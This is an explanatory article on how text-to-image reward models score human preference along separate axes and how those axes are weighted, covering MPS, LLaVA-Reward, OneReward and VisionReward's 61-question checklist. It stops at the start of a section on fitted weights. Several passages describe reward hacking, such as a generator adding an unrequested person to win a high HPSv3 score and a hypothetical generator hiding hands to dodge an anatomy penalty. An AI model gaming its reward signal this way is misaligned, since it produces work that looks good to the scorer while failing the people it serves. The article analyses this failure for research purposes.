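# Splitting human preference into axes in reward models for text-to-image generation, and the problem of weighting them

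## How text-to-image generators are trained on human preference

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, the network learns from a very large collection of captioned images what pictures look like and how words relate to them. In the second, developers adjust the network so that its output better matches what people want. Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every image produced during this stage, so researchers train another network, a reward model, to predict their judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a number that estimates how people would rate the image for that prompt.

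People judge a picture on several axes, such as whether it matches the prompt, whether it is well made and whether it is harmful. Some reward models score these axes separately and then combine the scores into one training signal, often as a weighted sum. Researchers have not settled how to set the weights or whether a weighted sum is a good way to combine the scores.

### From noise to an image

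Most generators in this literature are diffusion models or flow models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes both as turning noise into an image gradually, with coarse structure appearing first and fine detail later.

To train a diffusion model, developers take a real image, mix in a known amount of random noise and have the network predict the noise. They train the network to reduce the loss, which is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise and repeats, typically for dozens of steps. The network also receives the prompt at every step, so different prompts can turn the same starting noise into a cat or a bridge.

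A flow model instead predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the current noisy picture should move. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a simple version in which training draws a straight line from a noise sample $x_0$ to a real image $x_1$, and the correct velocity along that line is $x_1 - x_0$. Generation then follows the predicted velocities from noise to picture. Usually nothing after the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image.

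Neither loss has a term for whether people would like the image. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the faults that remain after this first stage: wrong numbers or attributes of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people find unattractive, and violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

People find it hard to score images consistently out of ten, but they can usually say which of two images they prefer. Reward models are therefore typically trained on preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. Some datasets also allow ties.

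The Bradley–Terry model connects these labels to scores. If a reward model $r$ gives image $A$ and image $B$ a score each for prompt $c$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

If $A$ scores 1.2 and $B$ scores 0.8, the difference is 0.4. Since $\sigma(0.4)$ is about 0.60, the model predicts that roughly six people in ten would choose $A$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

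Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed choices become more probable. For a pair with preferred image $x^w$ (the "winner") and rejected image $x^l$ (the "loser"), the logistic loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is about 0.51 if the annotator chose $A$ and about 0.91 if the annotator chose $B$. In either case, a training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the step is larger when the model had the order wrong. Lai and colleagues show that minimising this loss over many labels brings the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the rates at which people chose each image. A tie label pulls the two scores together.

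The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so 11.2 and 10.8 fit a label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.8. Because the two images in a pair always share a prompt, the labels do not determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. The label also does not record why the annotator preferred an image. An annotator who chose $A$ for its lighting and one who chose it because $B$ had six fingers on a hand produce the same data.

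### How the reward reaches the generator

A generator can be trained using the gradient of the reward. A reward model is a neural network, so one can compute how its score would change with a small change in the image and, by working backwards, with a small change in the generator. Training then adjusts the generator in the direction that raises the score. Xu, Liu and colleagues published an early method of this kind, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), together with ImageReward. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) names DRaFT and AlignProp as others.

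Sending the reward's gradient back through every step of a generation takes a lot of computation, so ReFL sends it back through only one. In tests on 40-step generations, the finished image was predicted at each step and scored. All scores were low up to step 15, but from about step 30 they generally distinguished good generations from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random step among the last ten, predicts the finished image from there and scores it. Always using the last step made training unstable. In a human evaluation on 466 real user prompts, the tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 won 58.8% of comparisons with the original. ReFL needs a reward whose gradient can be computed, so it can use a learned scoring network but not a bare yes-or-no verdict.

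**Reinforcement learning with GRPO.** Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. The generator makes several images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models, judges each image against others for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ images with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of image $i$ is

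$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Four images with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, which gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the steps that produced the last two images more likely and the steps that produced the first two less likely. Clipping limits how much any one update can gain from a large change. Scores for different prompts have no common zero, but this does not matter because the advantage subtracts the group's mean.

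Reinforcement learning works by trying alternatives, but a flow model's path from noise to image is deterministic. Flow-GRPO, the method from which most current work descends, therefore adds random noise at each step in a way that, in theory, leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that have followed it since mid-2025. They also point out a weakness of the basic version, which rewards only the finished image and gives every step the same credit, whether that step fixed the layout or sharpened a small detail.

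**DPO on selected pairs.** Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs, with no reward score in its loss. It starts from a standard objective that favors high reward but subtracts a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from a frozen copy of the original generator, called the reference. For any reward, the best generator under this objective makes each image more or less likely than the reference does, by a factor that depends on the image's reward. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the generator's likelihood to the reference's, plus a constant that is the same for every image under the prompt. The constant cancels when the loser's reward is subtracted from the winner's. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the generator can learn directly from the preference labels.

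For diffusion models the likelihood of a finished image is very costly to compute. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with an upper bound on the loss that involves only one randomly chosen step at a time, and at a single step the change in likelihood comes down to a change in the noise-prediction error. The resulting objective, in the notation of Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,\big[\Delta^w - \Delta^l\big]\Big),$$

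$$\Delta^w = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t,t)\|^2,$$

and $\Delta^l$ is the same expression for the losing image. The parts do the following:

- $x^w_t$ is the winning image after the addition of noise $\epsilon^w$, at a random step $t$ out of $T$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over pairs, steps and noise.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the generator in training predicts, and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is the prediction of the frozen reference.
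- $\Delta^w$ compares their errors on the winner. It is negative when the generator has become better than the reference at recovering the winner from noise.
- $\Delta^l$ is positive when the generator has become worse than the reference at recovering the loser.
- $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a factor that depends on how noisy the image is at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the generator back.

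The loss therefore falls when $\Delta^w$ drops below $\Delta^l$. If the error on the winner has shrunk by 0.02 and the error on the loser has grown by 0.01, the bracket is −0.03. The minus sign in front makes it positive, so the loss is lower than at the start. Here too, the loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the generator gets worse on both images, provided it gets worse faster on the loser.

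The pairs may come from human annotators or from a reward model, which scores a batch of generated images and selects a winner and a loser. In the second case, the reward does not appear in the loss, but it still determines what the generator learns, through the choice of pairs.

### The early single-score models

Three influential reward models from 2023 each reduce human preference to one number per image. ImageReward was trained on rankings from annotators whom a data company had recruited and trained. They ranked four to nine images for each prompt, and each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application, described in *Pick-a-Pic*, where people wrote their own prompts, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. For HPSv2, described in *Human Preference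 Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors and widened the range of images by using nine generators and adding real photographs.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward were all built from existing networks that relate images to text. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP, which represents a text and an image as two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. ImageReward uses BLIP, a network for the same kind of task. Training took little compute by current standards. PickScore, for example, took less than an hour on eight A100 processors.

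| Reward model | Human judgements | Accuracy on its own test set | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs | 65.1% | 65.3% (agreement between two annotators) |
| PickScore | 583,747 training examples | 70.5% | 68.0% (outsiders guessing the user's choice) |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 choices | 83.3% | 78.1% (agreement between two annotators) |

The accuracies are not comparable across rows. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agree more when the two images come from generators of very different quality, and their test set contains many such pairs. On ImageReward's test set, where all images come from Stable Diffusion, HPSv2 reached only 65.7%. Comparisons within each row are more informative. They show that a single score predicts one person's choice about as well as another person can, and people often disagree.

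These models are now the older generation. *HPSv3* (2025) extends the HPSv2 data with images from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. Newer reward models tend to build on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that CLIP tends to treat a prompt as a bag of words, so scorers built on it struggle with complex relations between text and image. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, both fine-tuned VLMs, with general VLMs such as Gemini 3 Flash that judge from instructions alone. Researchers still use PickScore and HPS v2.1 to evaluate GRPO methods, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes its human choices from the first version of Pick-a-Pic.

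### What one number hides

A reward model approximates human judgement imperfectly, so training can raise the reward score without improving what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. Kao and colleagues give an example from a generator trained against HPSv3 for 500 steps. The prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person who was not in the prompt, and the image still received a high HPSv3 score. More generally, they observe that scalar reward models over-reward bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and human-centred compositions. Keeping the generator closer to the reference generator during training limits reward hacking but also reduces the gains in reward.

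The chef's hat also illustrates a trade-off, since the image was less faithful to the prompt but more visually appealing, and its total score was high. The training data already contains such trade-offs. HPSv2's annotators were instructed to rank an image with better looks and fidelity above one that fits the prompt better. One example was a cat with two horns, where an image with elf ears instead of horns was to rank above a blurred and structurally broken one. Annotators were to use fit to the prompt as the deciding factor only when two images looked about equally good. This rule is defensible, but it determines how much one quality counts relative to another, and the finished score doesn't show this. ImageReward's annotators rated alignment, fidelity and harmlessness separately, but the reward model learned from their overall ranking. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often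 selects more attractive images than plain CLIP does, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

Single scores are much more accurate for some qualities than for others. On MJ-Bench, a benchmark whose pairs isolate one quality at a time, Zhou and colleagues report that HPS v2.1 chose the better image in 93.5% of pairs about visual artefacts, 70.1% about alignment with the prompt and 41.3% about safety, excluding ties. PickScore and ImageReward also fell below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on safety. This may be partly because sexual and violent prompts were filtered out of the data for PickScore and HPSv2, so annotators rarely had to weigh harm against beauty. A developer who saw only the overall score would not know that safety counted for so little in it.

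*VisionReward* starts from the complaint that existing reward models trade several factors off against each other in ways nobody can see. Scoring each quality separately makes the trade-offs visible. But the generator still needs a single signal to train on, so somebody has to decide how much each quality counts.

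## What a preference axis is and how reward models define one

An axis is one named aspect of preference that a reward model scores separately. Axis $k$ has a criterion in words, such as "the image matches the prompt", and a function $a_k(c,x)$ that scores image $x$ for prompt $c$. A higher score should mean that the image better meets the criterion. A reward model with $K$ axes returns the list $a_1, \dots, a_K$, whereas a single-score model returns only $r(c,x)$. Papers also call axes dimensions, perspectives or attributes.

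Annotators interpret the wording of the criterion, and a network then learns whatever patterns predict their labels. Two reward models can therefore both have an axis called "aesthetics" but reward different things.

### Four ways to build an axis

The most direct way to define preference axes is to collect human labels for each one by name. Annotators compare two images and say which looks better, then which matches the prompt better, and so on. A network learns to reproduce each set of answers.

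A fixed checklist breaks the criteria into yes/no questions that developers write once and use for every image. One question might be whether the hands have the right number of fingers. A VLM answers the questions, and the axis scores are computed from its answers. VisionReward uses a checklist of 61 questions.

Other systems write new questions for each prompt. For the chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, a language model could write "Is there a chef's hat?", "Is the hat conical?" and "Is the hat behind the snowball?" If a VLM answers yes to two of the three, the alignment score is 0.67. The method suits alignment better than beauty, because a prompt lists what the picture should contain but seldom describes what would make it beautiful. Scores for different prompts are also hard to compare, because one prompt may yield three easy questions and another twelve hard ones.

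Developers can also combine existing scorers. They might use CLIP score for alignment, a text-recognition program for lettering, and Aesthetic Score, a network that rates how an image looks without seeing the prompt. This requires no new labels, but each scorer has its own scale and training data, and two of them may measure the same quality, so that it counts twice.

### The Multi-dimensional Preference Score

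Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected human labels by axis on a large scale. The team, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gathered 66,389 prompts and balanced them across seven categories, such as characters, scenes and food. Nine generators produced 607,541 images, which the team arranged into 918,315 pairs. Four-fifths of the pairs set two different generators against each other. Three annotators judged each pair on four axes:

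- Aesthetics covers composition, light, colour, clarity, tone, style, depth of field, atmosphere and artistry.
- Detail quality covers texture, hair, light and shadow, distorted faces and limbs, deformed objects and blur.
- Semantic alignment covers whether the objects, their number, their attributes and their positions match the prompt, with nothing missing or superfluous.
- Overall assessment combines these aspects with the annotator's own subjective preferences.

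The definitions overlap. Clarity counts under aesthetics and blur under detail quality, so a blurred image can lose on two axes for one fault.

Annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 on every axis. The team reduced each annotator's two ratings to a winner or a tie, then averaged the results of the three annotators. Inspectors rechecked a fifth of the data.

The reward model trained on these labels, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), is a single network built on CLIP. It produces all four scores by changing which words of the prompt it can use. A short list of words represents each axis. The list for aesthetics is light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. The network compares every word of the prompt with every word on the list, averages the results for each prompt word, and discards prompt words whose average falls below a threshold. It does this inside a cross-attention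 layer, where each part of the image takes in information from the prompt:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M_k\right)V.$$

Here $Q$ comes from the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt, and $d$ is the length of the feature vectors. $M_k$ is the condition mask for axis $k$. It is 0 for relevant words and $-\infty$ for irrelevant ones, so the softmax gives irrelevant words exactly zero attention. In one example, the mask for aesthetics keeps words such as "pink" and "bright", while the mask for alignment keeps "inside" and "background". A short prompt may have no relevant words, so the network computes the axis score by comparing the layer's output with a summary of the whole prompt. Training uses the Bradley–Terry probability for each axis and adds up the four losses.

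The following table gives the percentage of test pairs on which several scorers agreed with the annotators.

| Scorer | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Aesthetic Score | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| PickScore | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| MPS without the mask | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 74.1 |
| A separate MPS network for each axis | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 73.5 |
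| MPS | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

CLIP score comes within about a point of MPS on alignment, and Aesthetic Score does the same on aesthetics, although neither was trained on these labels. A combination of existing scorers would have been competitive with MPS on those two axes. MPS improves most on detail, where none of the older scorers exceeded 62.1%.

Compared with networks trained on one axis each, the network with the mask is about eight points more accurate on detail. Comparing the same network with and without the mask gives a gain of 26 points, but this overstates the benefit. The words that describe an axis enter the network only through the mask, so without it the network returns the same score for all four axes. On test sets from other projects, the gain in overall accuracy is small. MPS reached 67.5% on ImageReward's test set and 83.5% on HPSv2's, which is 1.8 and 0.2 points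 above the HPSv2 model.

MPS does not calculate its overall score from the other three. Annotators gave a separate overall label, and the network predicts it separately, using a word list that joins the other three lists. The overall score therefore doesn't show how the axes combine. Suppose one image wins on aesthetics, the other wins on alignment, and the annotators prefer the first overall. They may give aesthetics more weight. They may weigh the two equally but have seen a large gap in aesthetics and a small one in alignment, which the training labels no longer show because the team kept only the winner. They may treat alignment as a minimum standard that both images met. Or something outside the three axes may have determined their preference. A developer who wants to train a generator on the axis scores would need to know which explanation is true, because each implies a different reward.

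Rich Human Feedback, a smaller dataset of 18,000 generated images, also scores four dimensions.

### One adapter per axis, or one question per axis

LLaVA-Reward, Zhou and colleagues' model, gives each axis its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a larger network whose own parameters stay fixed. Here the larger network is a VLM with 4.2 billion parameters. To score a different axis, the user swaps the adapter. The model receives no description of the axis, so each axis is defined entirely by its adapter's training data. The alignment adapter was trained on 158,000 pairs and the visual-fault adapter on 84,000, both based on the separate ratings that ImageReward's annotators had given. The safety adapter was trained on about 8,100 images labelled safe or unsafe, and a fourth adapter on ImageReward's overall rankings.

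For some of the alignment data, Zhou and colleagues took an image that fits its prompt well, found the most similar other prompt in the dataset, and trained the model to score the image higher with its own prompt. Because both sides of the comparison use the same image, its appearance cannot explain the preference. These pairs, together with pairs that used a similar image instead of a similar prompt, raised alignment accuracy on MJ-Bench from 64.5% to 66.1%.

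*OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one VLM for all axes and names the axis in the question. The VLM takes two images and answers whether the first is better than the second on, say, structure. The probability of "yes" is the reward. The system is for image editing, where a user marks a region and the generator fills it, extends the picture or removes an object. Annotators picked the best and worst of four candidates on each axis independently. The same candidate could win on alignment and lose on aesthetics, and the team kept both labels.

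The VLM's accuracy differed by axis:

| Task | Text alignment | Consistency | Structure | Aesthetics | Removal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a region | 83.8% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 72.1% | – |
| Extending an image | 80.4% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.1% | – |
| Removing an object | – | – | – | – | 84.9% |

Gong and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on text alignment to the VLM's earlier training, which taught it to relate images to text. That is plausible, but people may also disagree more about beauty, which would limit the accuracy any model could reach. The table doesn't include agreement between annotators, which would separate the two explanations. The order reverses on MJ-Bench, where LLaVA-Reward chose correctly in 91.2% of pairs about visual artefacts but only 66.2% of pairs about alignment, excluding ties. Which axis is easier to judge depends heavily on how much the images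 in the test pairs differ.

During training, Gong and colleagues average the axes with equal weight. Forty participants found 69.0% of the resulting generator's filled regions usable, against 52.1% for the next best system. The participants rated consistency of texture and consistency of style separately, whereas the reward model had a single consistency axis. When the task was to extend an image, the new generator scored highest of all the systems on texture and lowest on style, both with and without a prompt. The comparison is with other companies' products, so it does not prove that the training caused this. But it shows that a generator can do well on one quality and badly on another within the same axis, a trade-off that the axis score does not show.

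### Whether the axes are separate

Aesthetic Score does not take the prompt as input, yet in the data of Zhang and colleagues it picks the better-aligned image in 69.4% of pairs. If alignment were unrelated to looks, the figure would be close to 50%. This is probably partly because most pairs in the dataset compare two generators, and strong generators are better at both. There may also be a halo effect, in which a general impression influences ratings of particular qualities. The annotators rated all four axes of a pair in one interface, so someone who found an image beautiful may have rated its fit to the prompt more generously. Giving each axis to different annotators would help to tell the two explanations apart, because it would reduce a halo effect but not a real link between the qualities.

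Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) studied the links between axes directly in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, which appeared at the AAAI-26 conference. They used more than a dozen open generators to make images from an existing collection of prompts. Over 40 AI researchers then each rated about 30 pairs of images on six axes and overall, using a five-point scale from "image 1 significantly better" to "image 2 significantly better". The axes were aesthetics, composition (the location and number of things), style, artefacts, anatomy and object adherence (whether the objects in the prompt were there at all). To keep artefacts separate from anatomy, the instructions limited artefacts to stray sparkles and unrendered patches, and excluded deformed objects.

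The overall rating correlated strongly with every axis except object adherence, and aesthetics was among the axes most closely tied to it. Composition and object adherence also correlated strongly with each other. Aesthetics correlated only weakly with style, as did anatomy with artefacts. The axes are therefore related but not interchangeable, and aesthetics is the best single proxy for overall preference.

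Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people. Its correlation with preference could also be low because the axis hardly varied. If both generators usually draw the objects in the prompt, most pairs tie on object adherence. People might still reject an image of a dog when they had asked for a horse. Correlations for one axis at a time also do not show how much each axis contributes when several change together, and weights fitted to correlated axes are hard to interpret.

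The data has other limits. Only one person rated each pair, so a halo effect could inflate every correlation, and the team could not measure agreement on individual pairs. As a substitute, they grouped the ratings by generator and calculated Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_a$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance would produce. It was well above zero for all seven ratings, and lower for style and artefacts than for the rest. AI researchers are also an unusual group of judges. On a subset of the pairs, however, their ratings correlated with those of college students at between 0.75 and 0.88, depending on the axis. The rankings of generators that followed from their overall ratings also agreed well with those of a much larger public arena, with a correlation of 0.87.

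The team asked several VLMs from 2024 the same questions. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50. Its agreement with people on single axes ranged from 0.34 for style to 0.50 for object adherence. Unlike the human ratings, its ratings on the six axes correlated only very weakly with one another. Parthasarathy and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMs have not learned how people relate the qualities of an image. It could also mean that GPT-4o was less subject to the halo effect, which would be an advantage. Or its axis ratings may have contained a lot of random error, which weakens any correlation. A low correlation between axes therefore does not prove that a model has separated them well.

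### Axes that do not apply and qualities without an axis

Some axes don't apply to every image. Raters can't judge whether hands look right in a landscape that has none, for example. Parthasarathy and colleagues let raters choose "not relevant", and raters often did so for style when the prompt named none, and for artefacts when neither image had any. This avoids meaningless labels but leaves fewer useful ones, to which the team attributes the lower agreement on those two axes. Gong and colleagues drop an axis for a set of candidates when the differences on it are negligible. They also leave out text alignment for object removal, since the user supplies no description. Zhang and colleagues had annotators rate every pair on all four axes, so when an axis hardly applied to a pair, annotators could only mark a tie or guess.

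A reward model that scores one image at a time has to give a hand score even to an image without hands. If it counts missing hands as a fault, it penalises landscapes. If it counts them as a pass, an image without hands outscores one with slightly flawed hands. A generator trained on that score could then hack the reward by cropping people at the wrist or putting their hands in their pockets, even though the axis works exactly as its designers specified.

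A set of axes can also miss qualities that people care about. The three specific axes in MPS do not cover safety, originality or humour. Annotators could consider these qualities when choosing the overall label, because its definition included their subjective preferences. But a developer who trains a generator on a sum of the three axis scores gives these qualities no weight. Adding axes reduces this problem but does not remove it, and makes it more likely that some axes will overlap or not apply to a given image.

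### What "interpretable" means here

Researchers often present axes as a way to make reward models interpretable, and they use the word in different senses. Gong and colleagues call VisionReward's axes interpretable because they have recognisable names, such as composition and safety. For Lu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *OmniQuality-R*, a reward is interpretable when the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Their VLM rates technical quality, aesthetics or alignment, depending on the instruction, and learns to go through the relevant factors, such as clarity and lighting, one by one. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ is

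$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{s}-s^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s^*$ is the correct score and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The formula contains nothing about the reasoning. A text that blames the lighting earns full reward if the number is right, even if the real fault is a twisted arm. The explanation may be accurate, but this reward does not check it.

Zhang and colleagues' attention maps show that MPS concentrates on colour and light when it scores aesthetics. This is weak evidence as far as the prompt's words are concerned, because the designers chose the words "light" and "color" to represent the axis and built the mask to keep whatever resembles them.

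Accuracy on pairs in which the axes conflict would be much better evidence that an axis measures the quality it is named after. When the same image wins on every axis, a model that only detects general quality gets every axis right. If aesthetics and detail had the same winner in 70% of pairs, a model that always picked the aesthetics winner would score 70% on detail without assessing detail at all. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy over all pairs, which therefore overstates how well a model distinguishes the axes.

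A stricter test changes one quality, keeps the others fixed, and checks that only the score for that axis moves. Parthasarathy and colleagues came close to this with artificial images. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body, half the time with joint angles that no real body could have, and asked a human evaluator and several VLMs whether the figure was correct. The human was right in 78.2% of cases, while GPT-4o was right in 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 52.0%, about what guessing would give. The VLMs tended to reject valid but energetic poses, such as a person kicking a ball. Newer VLMs may do better. It would have been hard to predict GPT-4o's failure from its anatomy ratings on the ordinary image pairs, which had correlated with human ratings at 0.40.

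A model can also pass such a test without improving on ordinary pairs. For composition, the team trained a smaller open VLM on artificial images to judge whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. It reached 91.2%, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o, but the training did not carry over to the ordinary pairs. The VLM had learned to judge relative position, which is only part of what people consider when they compare the composition of two pictures.

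## VisionReward: 61 yes/no questions and a weighted sum

VisionReward scores an image by having a VLM answer 61 yes/no questions, such as whether the main subject is prominent and whether the hands avoid serious errors. Each question has a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum of the answers. Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released the first version in December 2024, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. The group includes several people who worked on ImageReward.

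VisionReward trains the VLM to answer the questions using images that people have annotated in detail. It then learns the weights separately, using logistic regression on ordinary preference pairs.

### The checklist and its annotation

For images, VisionReward has five axes, which Xu and colleagues call dimensions. These divide into 18 sub-dimensions.

| Dimension | Sub-dimensions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
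| Alignment | match with the prompt | 1 |
| Composition | symmetry, object pairing, main object, richness, background | 13 |
| Quality | clarity, colour brightness, colour beauty, distinctness of lighting, beauty of lighting | 14 |
| Fidelity | realism of details, refinement of details, body, face, hands | 25 |
| Safety and emotion | emotion, safety | 8 |

Annotators picked one option from an ordered list for each sub-dimension, rather than answering the 61 questions directly, and the team converted each choice into yes/no answers. The options for clarity are very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry and completely blurry. The four clarity questions are whether the image is very clear, whether it is clear, whether it is not blurry and whether it is not completely blurry. Picking "ordinary" therefore gives the answers no, no, yes and yes.

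This conversion lets each step up the clarity scale have its own weight. If clarity were a single mark from 1 to 5 with one weight, every step would add the same amount to the score. With four questions, removing severe blur can add much more than turning a clear image into a very clear one.

For nearly all the questions, yes is the better answer. The exceptions ask whether the image contains a body, a face, hands, a background or any lighting. VisionReward uses these as masks, so the questions about hands should count only if the image has hands. This addresses the problem of scoring the hands in a landscape. The question about whether the image contains any lighting appears under two sub-dimensions, so the checklist has 60 different questions.

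The team annotated 48,000 images, a third of them from each of the datasets behind ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. At 61 answers per image, that makes about three million. Annotators made fewer decisions, at most about 860,000, because they chose from a list for each of 18 sub-dimensions and one choice produces several answers.

Xu and colleagues report 89.29% consistency between annotators, but raw agreement is easy to reach on questions where most images get the same answer. If 95% of images are harmless, two annotators who each say "harmless" at random 95% of the time, without looking at the images, will agree on about 90% of them.

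### Training the VLM to answer

The same imbalance is a problem for training, because a VLM could learn to call every image harmless and be right almost every time. For each question, Xu and colleagues therefore discarded examples of the more common answer until yes and no were about equally frequent. They then fine-tuned CogVLM2, an openly available VLM, on the remaining examples.

Balancing removed most of the data. The training set has 97,680 answers about 40,743 images, or about 2.4 per image, which is roughly 4% of the answers annotators gave for those images. Training ran for 1,500 steps with 64 examples each, so it used each answer about once. The team kept another 6,910 images for validation and testing. Because rare answers were as frequent as common ones in training, the VLM may give them too often on ordinary images.

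For images, VisionReward answers the alignment question with VQAScore, an existing method that involves no training on human preferences, instead of the fine-tuned VLM. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes VQAScore as the probability that a VLM assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. The alignment answer is therefore a number between 0 and 1, while every other answer is yes or no.

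### From answers to a score

Let $q_i(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ about image $x$ is yes, and 0 if it is no. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the reward is

$$R(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, q_i(x).$$

To learn the weights, Xu and colleagues took 44,000 preference pairs, 24,000 from the HPSv2 data (called HPDv2) and 20,000 from the ImageReward data. The VLM answers all the questions for both images in a pair. The probability that people prefer $A$ to $B$ then follows the Bradley–Terry model:

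$$p = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[q_i(A) - q_i(B)\big]\Big).$$

Questions with the same answer for both images cancel out. Logistic regression finds the weights that minimise the average logistic loss over the pairs. The VLM stays fixed during this step, so the regression fits only about 60 parameters.

The score for a single dimension $k$ is the part of the sum that comes from its own questions, $D_k$:

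$$R_k(x) = \sum_{i \in D_k} w_i\, q_i(x).$$

The five dimension scores add up to $R(x)$ with no further weights, so how much fidelity counts relative to composition depends entirely on the weights of the individual questions. Xu and colleagues also use the dimension scores to select training pairs in which one image is at least as good as the other on every dimension.

**An example with invented weights.** Suppose the checklist had only three questions.

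| Question | Invented weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image avoid being blurry? | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Are the colours beautiful? | 0.8 | yes | no |
| Are the hands essentially correct? | 0.5 | no | yes |

Image $A$ scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and image $B$ scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The difference is 0.3, so the predicted probability that people prefer $A$ is $\sigma(0.3)$, or about 57%. If the weight for hands rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and the answers for both images stay the same, $B$ scores 1.6 and $A$ still scores 1.4. The probability for $A$ falls to $\sigma(-0.2)$, or about 45%, and $B$ now ranks first.

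The regression fits its weights through many small corrections. If people preferred $A$, the prediction of 0.57 from the original weights is too low by about 0.43. A step of size 0.1 then raises the weight for colour by 0.043, to 0.843, and lowers the weight for hands by the same amount, to 0.457. The weight for blur doesn't change, because both images have the same answer to that question.

**Coding answers as +1 and −1.** The first version of VisionReward counted a "no" as −1 instead of 0. The new answer is $2q_i - 1$, so with weights $v_i$ the score becomes

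$$\sum_i v_i\,(2q_i - 1) = 2\sum_i v_i\, q_i - \sum_i v_i.$$

The last term is the same for every image, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Weights half as large therefore give the same differences. In the example, the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25 give $A$ a score of 0.45 and $B$ a score of 0.15, so the difference is again 0.3.

The two codings are only equivalent if every question has an answer. An image without hands, such as a landscape, has no answer to the questions about hands. If a program enters 0 for these questions, the 0/1 coding treats the landscape like a portrait with ruined hands. In the +1/−1 coding, 0 is halfway between yes and no, so the landscape gets neither the full reward nor the full penalty. Anyone who reuses the weights with a different coding has to account for missing answers and rescale VQAScore in the same way as the other answers.

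### The fitted weights

Xu and colleagues publish the weight of each question, so readers can check which qualities the reward depends on. The weights for each dimension add up as follows.

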